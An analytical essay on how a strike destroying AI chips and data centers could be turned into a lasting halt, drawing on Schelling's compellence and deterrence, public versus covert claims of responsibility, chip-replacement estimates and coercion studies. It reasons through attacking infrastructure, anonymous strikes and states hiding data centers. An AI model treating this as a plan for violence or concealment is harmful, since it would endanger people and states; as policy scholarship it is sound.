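# Preventing the rebuilding of AI compute after a strike: compellence, claims of responsibility and covert enforcement

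## A strike on AI compute and the vocabulary of coercion

AI compute is the specialized chips that train and run AI models, together with the data centers that house them and the factories that make them. Some people who think advanced AI could kill everyone have discussed what would happen if somebody destroyed most of it. Training would stop wherever the chips were gone. The later effects are much less clear, because engineers would still know how to design the chips, companies and governments would still have money to buy them, and the reasons for wanting advanced AI would remain. A state that lost its data centers to an attack may well want new ones even more.

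A strike therefore gains time, and how much depends on what the owners of the compute do next. According to one argument, they will rebuild unless someone threatens to strike again, and they must know who is making the threat, so the attacker has to identify itself. Most of the concepts in that argument come from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. Schelling uses "threat" for several different things, and a campaign against compute would require more than one of them.

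### From "burn all GPUs" to an enforced agreement

The best-known version of the strike is a thought experiment. Researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) use the term "pivotal act" for an action that removes or drastically reduces the danger from unsafe AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI will have to use it for such an act. He supposed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argued that even if all the big developers held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Someone would therefore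 have to stop the other developers, and his usual example of an act big enough to do that is "burn all GPUs".

Yudkowsky offered burning GPUs as a placeholder. He wrote that he does not advocate it and that it mildly overestimates the power a real pivotal act would need. The example is useful for testing alignment methods, because many clever-sounding ones fail immediately when asked to handle a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. He also thought it a poor choice on engineering grounds, since machines searching for chips in the open world would be needlessly hard to align. He picked an example he could disown because he expected every real candidate to remain outside the range of things people will discuss politely.

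The example is meant to measure an AI's power, so it leaves out what happens after the act. The test is whether the act stops somebody else from destroying the world within "six months or three years", which excludes new chips made in year four. Those chips might not matter, because an AI that had found every GPU once could presumably find the replacements too. But an ordinary state in the AI's place would lack most of that ability, so rebuilding would become the main problem.

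Yudkowsky's own policy proposal looks quite different. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. He replied in TIME that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, a cap, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use for training, and a record of every GPU sold. He proposed force only to uphold this agreement. If a country outside it builds a large GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

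In notes added two days later, he insisted that the allies should announce all this well in advance, because states can stumble into wars when they don't make clear what they will fight over. He conceded to critics that most agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance prepared to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He named Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

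In the 2022 example, the chips burn whatever their owner does, whereas under the 2023 proposal a government can learn beforehand what will bring an airstrike, who will launch it and how to avoid it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky later described this second kind of force as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". MIRI's work has moved in the same direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, 2025) proposes that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting how large AI training runs may be. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, discussed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible measures against violators, and Abecassis, also of MIRI, presents the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

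### Schelling's distinctions

The first chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes two uses of force. Brute force gets a result by physical action, whatever the other side chooses, while coercion changes the other side's choice by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. In traffic, for example, a bulldozer can push its way through, but the driver of an ordinary car who wants to go first can only threaten a collision that would damage both cars. That threat works only if the other car has a driver who is watching and wants to avoid the damage.

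Brute force and coercion often differ in purpose rather than in the weapon used. Bombing a data center to destroy its chips is brute force, while bombing it so that the owner will not build another is coercion, even though the wreckage looks the same. Schelling argues that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. An attacker can destroy chips without the owner's collaboration, but keeping the site empty for ten years requires it, unless the attacker can strike again each time the owner rebuilds.

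The same bomb can also coerce some people and merely obstruct others. The raids on London in 1940 were meant to frighten Londoners, but Schelling remarks that for Churchill the fear was a cause of inefficiency because it made people late for work. A strike on compute might likewise coerce companies but only obstruct their government. It could scare private investors off new data centers, leaving the government with a financing problem that it could solve with public money.

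In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling divided coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military readers, gives the example of a homeowner who installs an alarm and puts up a sign to tell burglars about it. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, stop or undo something. In June 1945, for example, French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and arguments had failed to move them. President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley, and it left. Deterrent punishment comes if the target acts, while compellent punishment often has to begin first and continue until the target acts.

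Both kinds of coercion need an assurance, a promise that the target will escape the harm if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will keep him alive. Schelling sometimes warned his children vaguely that bad behavior would make him angry, and one of them could undo the threat by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already." A strike on compute has the same problem because the target has already lost its chips, and Biddle notes that a state which has suffered all it can has no reason to concede. The attacker therefore needs to threaten something still unharmed that the state values, such as its next data center.

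Those two options correspond to another distinction, between denial and punishment, which *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces to the strategist Glenn Snyder in 1961, five years before Schelling's book. Denial threatens to make the forbidden project fail, while punishment threatens harm beyond the project, enough to outweigh whatever the target hopes to gain. NATO's threat to defeat a Russian advance on the ground is denial, and the threat of American nuclear retaliation is punishment. Biddle explains that both methods serve compellence as well as deterrence. For compute, denial would mean threatening to destroy whatever the owner builds before it can be used. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies mostly on such threats. Denial is very close to brute force, since carrying out the threat means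 destroying the new hardware, but it still counts as coercion if the owner gives up before the attacker acts.

### Which threat a rebuilding state would face

Suppose a strike has destroyed most of a country's AI chips. Telling its government not to begin rebuilding is deterrence, while telling it to stop work already under way, or to give up the chips that survived, is compellence. Schelling treated the demand to stop something as a mixed case because it sounds like "don't", but the target has to change what it is doing, and the threatener may have to act first. A real campaign would almost certainly need both deterrence and compellence, because no strike is likely to destroy every chip, and some construction will have begun before anyone issues a demand.

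The boundary between deterrence and compellence would also move. A state can order equipment, train staff and prepare a site, each step too small to justify an attack, until the attacker finds a half-built data center and its deterrent threat has already failed. Something like this happened in Cuba in 1962. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against installing weapons there, but they arrived anyway, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. He had the navy surround the island, which left the following decision to the Soviet government. It had about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to turn back. Schelling thought Kennedy was partly lucky to have such a move available. An embargo on chipmaking equipment might similarly leave the next decision to the state that is rebuilding, but a second bombing would not.

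### Why compellence is harder

Three of Schelling's reasons bear directly on compute. The first is who has to take the initiative. Someone who deters can set up the threat and wait, perhaps forever, while someone who compels has to start something and be able to sustain it until the pressure works. A government that can carry out airstrikes for one night may be unable to continue them for a year.

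The demand also needs a deadline. Without one, the target can keep putting off compliance, so the demand has no force. The deadline has to leave enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no need to. A demand to surrender surviving chips has to allow time to find, count and ship them, and the owner could use or hide them during that time.

The last reason is that submission is visible. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island held by its rivals on Taiwan, and could go on saying that it would take the island when it chose. The Soviet Union could not pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Similarly, a government that never starts rebuilding can blame the cost or a shortage of electricity, but if it stops construction a week after an ultimatum, its rivals and its own public can see that it has given in.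 Schelling saw a case for making demands privately, or leaving them somewhat vague, so that complying is less embarrassing.

It is difficult to say how much harder compellence is than deterrence in practice. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. This figure is at best a rough base rate, because it varies with how each author classifies cases and covers compellent threats in general. Biddle adds that deterrence without nuclear weapons fails more often than people who know little history expect.

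A demand not to rebuild poses another problem because it has no end date. Schelling discussed demands that the target stop an activity and not resume it. They require a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat that the coercer can repeat. When British aircraft bombed the villages of Arab tribes between the world wars, Britain's terms included literal hostages, apparently in part so that it could enforce them without bombing again. Arguments about compute usually go straight to repeated strikes, but a state might instead accept inspectors, or store its chips in a third country, as a guarantee of good behavior.

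### Four ways of owning a strike

All of this assumes that the target knows who is making the demands. After a strike, an attacker can make a public claim of responsibility, make a private acknowledgement to the target alone, stay silent, or deny responsibility. Denying responsibility is unrelated to "denial" in Snyder's sense.

Publicly claiming the strike sends a message to every state that might build AI compute, including those that were not attacked, but it also makes later compliance a public submission. Acknowledging it privately spares the target some of that embarrassment, which was Schelling's reason for quiet demands, but does not warn other countries unless the attacker contacts them too. If the attacker says nothing, the target has to guess. An attacker that denies the strike can hardly use it to make demands, but it can still back down. Schelling compares this to a driver who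 nudges another car's fender, blames an impetuous chauffeur, and loses no face if the push fails.

Attribution is when the target or outsiders work out who carried out the strike, and it is separate from what the attacker says. Investigators may name a silent attacker within days. A public claim of responsibility may be false, or nobody may believe it.

With these terms the argument for a known author runs as follows:

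1. Owners can replace destroyed compute soon enough that a single strike brings only a temporary halt.
2. The attacker cannot, or will not, go on destroying new hardware indefinitely, so a lasting halt depends on the owners choosing not to rebuild.
3. They will choose that only if they know what the attacker forbids and what they gain by complying.
4. They must also believe that rebuilding would bring another strike.
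5. Only an attacker that they can identify can convince them of these things, so the attacker has to claim the strike.
6. The claim invites retaliation, which the attacker has to be able to survive or prevent.

If the second step is wrong, the rest hardly matters, because an attacker that could keep destroying replacements would not need anyone's compliance. The fifth step needs more support, since it shows at most that the target must know who struck, and a private message might be enough for that.

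## How soon destroyed compute is replaced if no one threatens a second strike

The argument that the attacker's identity should be known begins with the claim that owners can replace destroyed compute quickly. Whether they can depends on what survives the strike, because chips, data centers and chip factories take very different times to replace. If the data centers and chip factories survive, owners could replace the lost chips in about nine months.

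### Factories and data centers

Chip factories take the longest to replace. C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026), from a Washington think tank, estimates two to four years for construction, sometimes longer. Wei gave a longer estimate of five to seven years on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), but it includes the time needed to invent a new manufacturing process. A company rebuilding a lost factory would already know its process, so three to five years is the better guide. This assumes an experienced company whose suppliers will sell to it. A country without access to foreign equipment could need much longer.

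Even governments with no interest in AI would want the factories restored, because chip shortages are expensive for other industries too. CNAS notes that the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021 when it ran short of chips costing only a few dollars each. Phone chips and AI chips compete for the same advanced production lines, so a factory that a government restores for its phone makers can also make AI chips.

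Data centers take less time to replace. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a site drawing a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that timelines in Epoch's data range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a smaller, 100-megawatt data center would take to start operating in ten countries. The estimate is 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, plus another year to bring the whole site online. Much of the wait is for electricity. The American figure is the average of 18 months for sites that generate their own power at first and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. The raw averages for these two groups were 13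 and 25 months, but the paper raises them because grid queues have lengthened and Epoch's database may overrepresent unusually fast projects.

These figures are from peacetime, unlike those for the repairs that followed the 2026 attacks on data centers. An owner that is rebuilding might be faster, since it already has the land and perhaps a grid connection, or slower, because every other owner would be ordering the same transformers and hiring the same electricians. It would certainly want to hurry, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A company should be willing to pay double for electricity if that gets the site running a year earlier.

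### A model of chip replacement

If a strike destroys only installed chips, replacement can start without any new construction, because the factories are still running. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth reflects both more chips and better ones.

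According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about three-fifths of the capacity at the end of that year was in chips less than a year old.

A rough model, the author's own and not Epoch's, turns this growth into a replacement time. Call current output F, in computing power per year, and suppose that it has always grown at a continuous rate g. Adding up all past output gives a stock of F/g. Now suppose a strike destroys every installed chip, while the factories survive and their output keeps growing. After T years they have made (F/g)(e^(gT) − 1). That equals the old stock when e^(gT) = 2, so

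T = ln 2 / g,

which is one doubling time. For 2.5-fold yearly growth, g is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 a year, and T is about nine months. If output instead stays flat from the day of the strike, the factories need 1/g, about 13 months.

Catching up with where the industry would have been is harder than returning to the old level, but that gap also closes fairly fast. In the same model, the stock of compute one year after the strike is 60 percent of what it would otherwise have been. After two years it is 84 percent, and the industry is only about two months behind.

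The biggest assumption is that buildings and power are waiting for the new chips. This is reasonable for a strike that destroyed only chips, since it would leave powered buildings empty, and CNAS finds that chips had already become scarcer than power in 2026. If the strike destroyed the buildings too, nine months is too short, because chips could arrive long before there was anywhere to plug them in. A large new site takes 2.1 years, and if output kept growing for that long, the factories would make almost six times the lost computing power before the site opened. More likely, buyers would cancel orders and the factories would slow down. But an industry that more than doubles every year already has next year's data centers under construction, and any that survived would shorten the wait for buildings.

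The formula assumes that output grew steadily in the past, which makes the estimated replacement time slightly too long. Output grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so older chips are a smaller share of the stock than the formula implies, and there is less to replace. The error is small because, even in the formula, less than a tenth of today's computing power dates from before 2024. Counting chips that owners have already retired also makes the estimate too long.

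Future growth could be faster or slower than estimated. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Chipmakers are also wary of expanding for customers who may then disappear. According to CNAS, they expanded after the pandemic, then found that buyers had been ordering twice to be sure of getting enough. After a strike, chipmakers would have to guess which customers were going to rebuild, and some might wait to find out. A government could remove that doubt by paying in advance or by giving AI chips priority over phone chips.

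Delivery also takes time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its use by OpenAI. This delay doesn't change the model's estimate if chips already on their way survive the strike, because they keep arriving. If they are destroyed too, a three-month lag raises the estimate from nine months to nearly eleven.

All of this describes the world's total stock of compute, which may be the wrong thing to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that the developers of the most advanced models use a minority of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their share were a third and governments sent them every new chip. They would regain their old computing power in under four months, while everyone else waited. A country under an embargo would get few or no new chips, so its government could learn almost nothing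 about its own recovery from the global average.

### Why a limit on compute has to tighten

Counting chips also understates how fast capability returns, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Yudkowsky's proposed cap on training had to fall over time because a fixed cap that blocks a dangerous model today will allow one later, even if nobody breaks it.

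The rate of this improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. People still often quote this estimate, which is equivalent to nearly threefold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho's estimate includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, which the older studies mostly miss. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

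Suppose governments set a cap of 100 units of training compute and want it to go on blocking the same capability. At threefold a year it must fall to about 33 after one year and 11 after two. Ho's range gives very different schedules:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 50 | 25 |
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 33 | 11 |
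| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10 | 1 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 | 0.04 |

At the low end, inspectors could keep looking for large data centers for years, but at tenfold they would soon be looking for something a hundredth of the size.

The same effect shortens the delay from a strike. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, it would take about six months instead of nine before the partly rebuilt stock could train what the old stock could. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would take less than five months.

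Those figures are probably exaggerated, because they are based on the assumption that the improvements continue while most of the chips are missing. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that most of the gains in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) came from innovations that help more as compute grows. In an example Ho gives from that research, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in small experiments and by a factor of 26 in experiments thirty times larger. Developers confined to small training runs would lose part of that advantage, so the required cap might fall more slowly than past trends suggest. However, the experiments were tiny by modern standards, and the researchers had to extrapolate a long way.

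A developer that is rebuilding has an advantage over a pioneer because somebody has already reached the capability it wants. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute that any later model needed to match an earlier one, and one way of averaging the results shows that amount falling 60-fold a year. Some of this may come from copying. Developers can train a small model on a large one's output, and Ho cites an early case in which the small model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities using 3 percent of its training compute. The stored models or data that make this possible survive the destruction of chips if copies exist elsewhere. The faster estimates may therefore be more relevant to a state trying to recover what it had, while the effect of a cap meant to stop capabilities nobody has reached depends on progress at the frontier.

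Another Epoch figure is easy to confuse with these. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost for an AI to reach a given benchmark score, measured as the price per question answered, has fallen 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, a newer model did as well for a few hundredths of a cent a question.

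This is the cost of running a finished model, whereas a cap on training limits the computation used to make one. The two can move in opposite directions, because a developer may spend more on training a small model so that each answer costs less. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove those two influences in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found prices falling five- to tenfold a year, of which better algorithms accounted for about threefold. Applying the 13-fold rate to the cap of 100 would wrongly cut it to 0.6 after two years.

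The price of answers matters if the aim is to stop people from using existing models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A small number of surviving or replacement chips could therefore restore a good deal of ordinary AI use while large training runs remained impossible.

### What a delay is worth by itself

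A nine-month delay could be enough if researchers were already close to a method for controlling advanced AI, or governments were close to an agreement, since they might finish before anyone trained the next generation of models. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of only six months. The attacker would not have to persuade the compute's owners of anything, or even identify itself.

A strike might also make an agreement easier to verify. The largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and inspectors under a treaty signed today would first have to find them. After a strike that destroyed nearly all of them, inspectors could register the replacements as they left the factory. Each month of delay would make this harder by adding to the stock of unregistered chips.

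The delay could also be longer than an estimate based only on the number of chips lost. Ho discusses the possibility that fast software progress depends on growing training compute. If it does, a strike would slow progress in algorithms as well as hardware. But researchers disagree about how strong this bottleneck is, and Ho thinks AI systems doing the research might find ways around it.

Safety research needs chips too. During a voluntary pause, researchers could keep studying the most advanced models. After a strike, they might have no chips to run those models on, and they would lose the AI assistants that now do part of their work. Companies would have to choose whether to use their first replacement chips for safety experiments or for paying customers, while their rivals faced the same choice. A delay that stops safety and capabilities research equally does little to solve the safety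 problem.

An agreement would also be difficult to reach, because governments would be negotiating just after an attack, quite possibly with the state they suspected of carrying it out. Some would conclude that they needed a treaty, while others would decide to build hidden data centers. Governments have also bombed nuclear programs to gain time, with mixed results. Negotiators starting from nothing seem unlikely to agree on limits and inspections in nine months. Delay alone looks most useful if an agreement was nearly complete before the strike, but that is also when an attack would put the most diplomatic progress at risk.

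## What a rebuilding state has to be told

If nine months is not long enough, a lasting halt depends on governments deciding not to rebuild. To decide that, a government has to know what the attacker forbids, what will happen if it disobeys, who is making the threat, and that it will be safe if it complies. *The Diplomacy of Violence* gives an example from Herodotus that has all four. According to Herodotus, the Persians told their ambassadors to promise some Ionian cities that their houses and temples would be safe if they abandoned their allies. If the cities insisted on fighting, the ambassadors had to say exactly what would follow, including slavery for the inhabitants and the loss of their land. The cities knew who had sent the ambassadors and could give them an answer.

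An attacker that destroys AI chips and says nothing leaves its victims to work all this out for themselves.

### What an anonymous strike leaves out

The victims might not realize that anyone is demanding something. If only one or two sites burn, a government might blame an accident and rebuild with better safety equipment. It might blame a small group that is unlikely to get a second chance, and rebuild with more guards. Or it might suspect that a rival wanted to weaken it before starting a war. It would then want its chips back as soon as possible, and it might attack the rival first. The government has a reason not to rebuild only if it suspects a continuing campaign against AI compute.

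The choice of targets would convey part of the message. If fires in a dozen countries destroyed AI chips and nothing else, few governments would believe it was an accident, and most could guess the general purpose. Schelling points out that in 1847 the American army did not have to describe what it could do to Mexico City, because it had shelled Vera Cruz into submission a month earlier. But the Mexican government knew whose army it was and could negotiate with it.

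A government that guessed the purpose of the strike would also need to know the red line, the action that would bring another strike. It would not know whether it could have chips for weather forecasting, whether companies could run existing models if they trained no new ones, or whether a data center a tenth of the old size was small enough. Schelling thought a victim might need assurance about "what is not wanted" as well as knowledge of what is. A cautious government might give up more than the attacker cared about, while a bolder one would build whatever it thought it could get away with, and the attacker would have to enforce a limit it had never stated.

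An anonymous strike can convey a threat of denial, because the target can infer from the wreckage that whoever destroyed these chips may be able to destroy the next ones. It can hardly convey a threat of punishment, because the attacker harmed nothing beyond the chips and never threatened to.

Knowing who attacked helps the target judge whether the attacker has the will and means to strike again. Biddle mentions Don Corleone's "offer he can't refuse" in *The Godfather*, a threat that people take seriously because they know what he is willing to do. The target also needs to know whom to answer. If the attacker stayed anonymous, a government that wanted to surrender its remaining chips would have nobody to hand them to. It could announce that it was giving up, and even invite foreign inspectors, but it would get no promise in return. It could not ask what the demand meant, or offer to accept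 a limit instead of a ban. If it blamed the wrong country, it might make useless concessions in an unrelated border dispute.

A coercer can make a demand without giving its name, as ransomware gangs often do. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the political scientist Reid Pauly discusses WannaCry, a virus that struck 230,000 computers in May 2017. Criminals later linked to North Korea encrypted people's files and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. The demand was clear, but after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly argues that victims had no reason to expect their files back, and the hackers in fact made little effort to restore them. Distrust can't explain every refusal, since some victims presumably had backups or didn't need the files. Still, an anonymous attacker could tell governments exactly what it wanted and meet the same distrust.

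### When rebuilding pays

A simple model, the author's own, helps to separate the parts of this decision. Its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a state gains B from rebuilt compute, pays K to build it, and expects to lose it to another strike with probability s. Rebuilding pays if

(1 − s)B − K > 0.

With B = 10 and K = 3, the state breaks even at s = 0.7, so denial works only if the state thinks a second strike has more than a 70 percent chance. If each strike also brings a punishment P, the condition becomes

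(1 − s)B − K − sP > 0,

and a punishment of 4 lowers the break-even point to 0.5. If fear of a rival raises B to 30, denial alone needs s above 0.9. The same punishment of 4 now brings the threshold down only to about 0.8, and the attacker would have to threaten 24 to get it back to 0.5.

The state's decision depends on its belief about s, which a claim of responsibility can change. Suppose that a continuing campaign would destroy the new site with 90 percent probability, and that without a campaign the site is safe. After an anonymous strike, the government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it faces a campaign, so it puts s at 0.36 and rebuilds. The attacker then claims the strike and promises more. Although the attacker is no stronger than before, the government now puts the chance of a campaign at 90 percent. That raises s to 0.81, which is enough to stop a state for which B is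 10 from rebuilding.

The attacker's claim may also raise B. A government that learns that a feared rival destroyed its data centers will probably want new ones more than it did when it suspected a small group. At s = 0.81, rebuilding becomes worthwhile again once B exceeds about 16. A claim could therefore more than double the expected risk of a second strike and still fail to prevent rebuilding.

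The timing of the second strike matters too. The formula assumes the state gets nothing from compute that it later loses. If the state could collect half of B before the strike, rebuilding would be worth 5 − 3 = 2 even if the strike were certain, and the attacker could not prevent rebuilding by denial alone. A state can also spend more to lower its risk. Suppose an ordinary data center costs 3 and has an 80 percent chance of being lost, while a hidden one costs 5 and has a 40 percent chance. On average, the state would lose 1 by building the ordinary one and gain 1 by building the hidden one.

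An attacker that allows some compute needs only a weaker threat. Suppose a state that complies may run a civilian data center with a net value of 3, but loses this option if it builds the forbidden one. Rebuilding then has to be worth more than 3, and the break-even point falls from 0.7 to 0.4. This is a larger effect than the punishment had, but it requires a clear rule about which chips are civilian, and the state must believe that the attacker will leave those chips alone.

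### Pauly's assurance dilemma

The punishment in the model also depends on a promise. It lowered the threshold to 0.5 because the state expected to escape it by complying. Let q be the probability that the attacker punishes the state even if it complies. Then rebuilding pays if

(1 − s)B − K > (s − q)P.

If the state expects punishment to be equally likely whatever it does, s equals q and the right-hand side is zero. The threshold then returns to 0.7, however severe the punishment.

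Pauly thinks coercers create much of this problem themselves. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book, defines the "assurance dilemma" as a trade-off in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable make its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly gives several reasons a target might expect punishment anyway, even from a sincere coercer.

A rebuilding state may doubt that giving up compute will end the pressure on it, because the coercer has other complaints. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty because, in Pauly's account, they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. A state hostile enough to destroy another's AI chips will probably also have quarrels with it about territory, trade or human rights. The coercer would have to tie the threat of further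 strikes to compute alone and keep its other threats separate.

The target may also fear an attack by another government. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, after Israel had decided against airstrikes for the time being. Pauly treats that decision as part of what made the bargain possible, since Israel was not a party to it and could have spoiled it. Several governments might want the same data centers gone, and one government's promise not to attack does little to reassure the target if another can still do so. An anonymous attacker cannot show that it controls its allies, because nobody knows who they are.

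Complying can also reveal information that makes the coercer demand more. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programs for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in, but disclosed only what it thought they already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. A full declaration of surviving chips would satisfy an honest inspector, but an attacker acting in bad faith could use it as a target list.

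The United States and Britain found a partial remedy with Libya in 2003. They showed Muammar Qaddafi's government what they already knew about its nuclear purchases, so that it would give less away by confessing. An attacker could likewise show a rebuilding state what it knew about surviving chips, although this might reveal the attacker's identity.

In Pauly's four cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), doubts about the promise delayed a bargain more often than doubts about the threat. When the invasion of Iraq made American threats more believable, Qaddafi responded by asking for assurances. These are only four of at least twenty-one episodes in which states threatened sanctions or force over nuclear programs, and Iran in 2003 fits this pattern less well. The same invasion frightened Iran into cutting back its weapons work that year, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly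 replies that the concession was partial, since the work moved underground and into activities that were easier to deny. With compute, an attacker might similarly get a government to abandon its largest data centers, only for it to build smaller ones in secret.

Libya's later history makes such a promise harder to believe. Eight years after Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program, American and British airpower helped to overthrow him. Iran still agreed to a nuclear deal in 2015, so governments can evidently make a deal despite such a precedent, though they are unlikely to forget it.

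### Why strong coercers often fail

If promises matter this much, very powerful states may be bad at coercion, because nothing forces them to keep their word. The best-known data do show strong states doing badly. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened force if it refused. He coded compliance as full, partial or absent, and targets complied in full 87 times, or 41.4 percent. Only voluntary compliance counts, so the American threat to Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure, even though the war that followed drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait.

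| Episodes | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized troops or made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such demonstration | 48 | 12.5% |

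These comparisons do not adjust for differences between the cases. Strong states may choose harder cases or make larger demands, and weak states may threaten only when they are fairly sure of winning. The nuclear figure is based on six successes.

The data are even less direct evidence about a ban on rebuilding. Sechser left out threats meant to stop a state from returning to a recent status quo, which would include a demand not to rebuild. A demand to surrender surviving chips, or to stop construction already under way, could qualify, but not if the two states were by then at war. Sechser also excluded unstated demands, because a target might fail to comply simply by misunderstanding them. The data therefore include no silent attackers to compare with attackers that identified themselves. The 41 percent rate of full compliance comes from cases in which the threatening state had the advantages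 of being known, making clear demands and acting in peacetime.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that strong states have a poor record because their targets are thinking about the next demand. Giving in damages a state's reputation and may invite more threats. The coercer could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong states tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and offer too little. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested part of the idea on more than 200 threats and found that targets give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges.

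Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, prefer a simpler account. The target may expect further demands whether or not it looks tough, so it might as well keep what it has for now. If Sechser is right, an attacker could win over a rebuilding state with a large enough side payment, such as money or access to AI services. If Cebul and colleagues are right, the attacker mostly needs a record of keeping its promises, which it would struggle to start building just after bombing its neighbors' data centers.

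Strong states may also fail because they ask for too much. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer choosing how much to demand. A larger demand gains more if the target accepts it but makes war more likely, and a more powerful coercer is more willing to take that risk. In 1939 Stalin demanded islands, a naval base and border territory from Finland, and conceded little because he did not believe the Finns would dare to fight. They did fight, and although the Soviet Union eventually took more land than it had demanded, perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died. An equally confident attacker might forbid all AI chips when a limit on large training clusters would have been enough.

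Military superiority can still make a country's threats more effective. In 2018 Cebul and colleagues gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied which country was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. Chinese superiority made respondents less confident that China would stop if it got the islands, but it increased their belief in the threat by about twice as much, and on balance it made them more willing to concede. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents were about 13 percent less willing to resist and found the threat no less believable.

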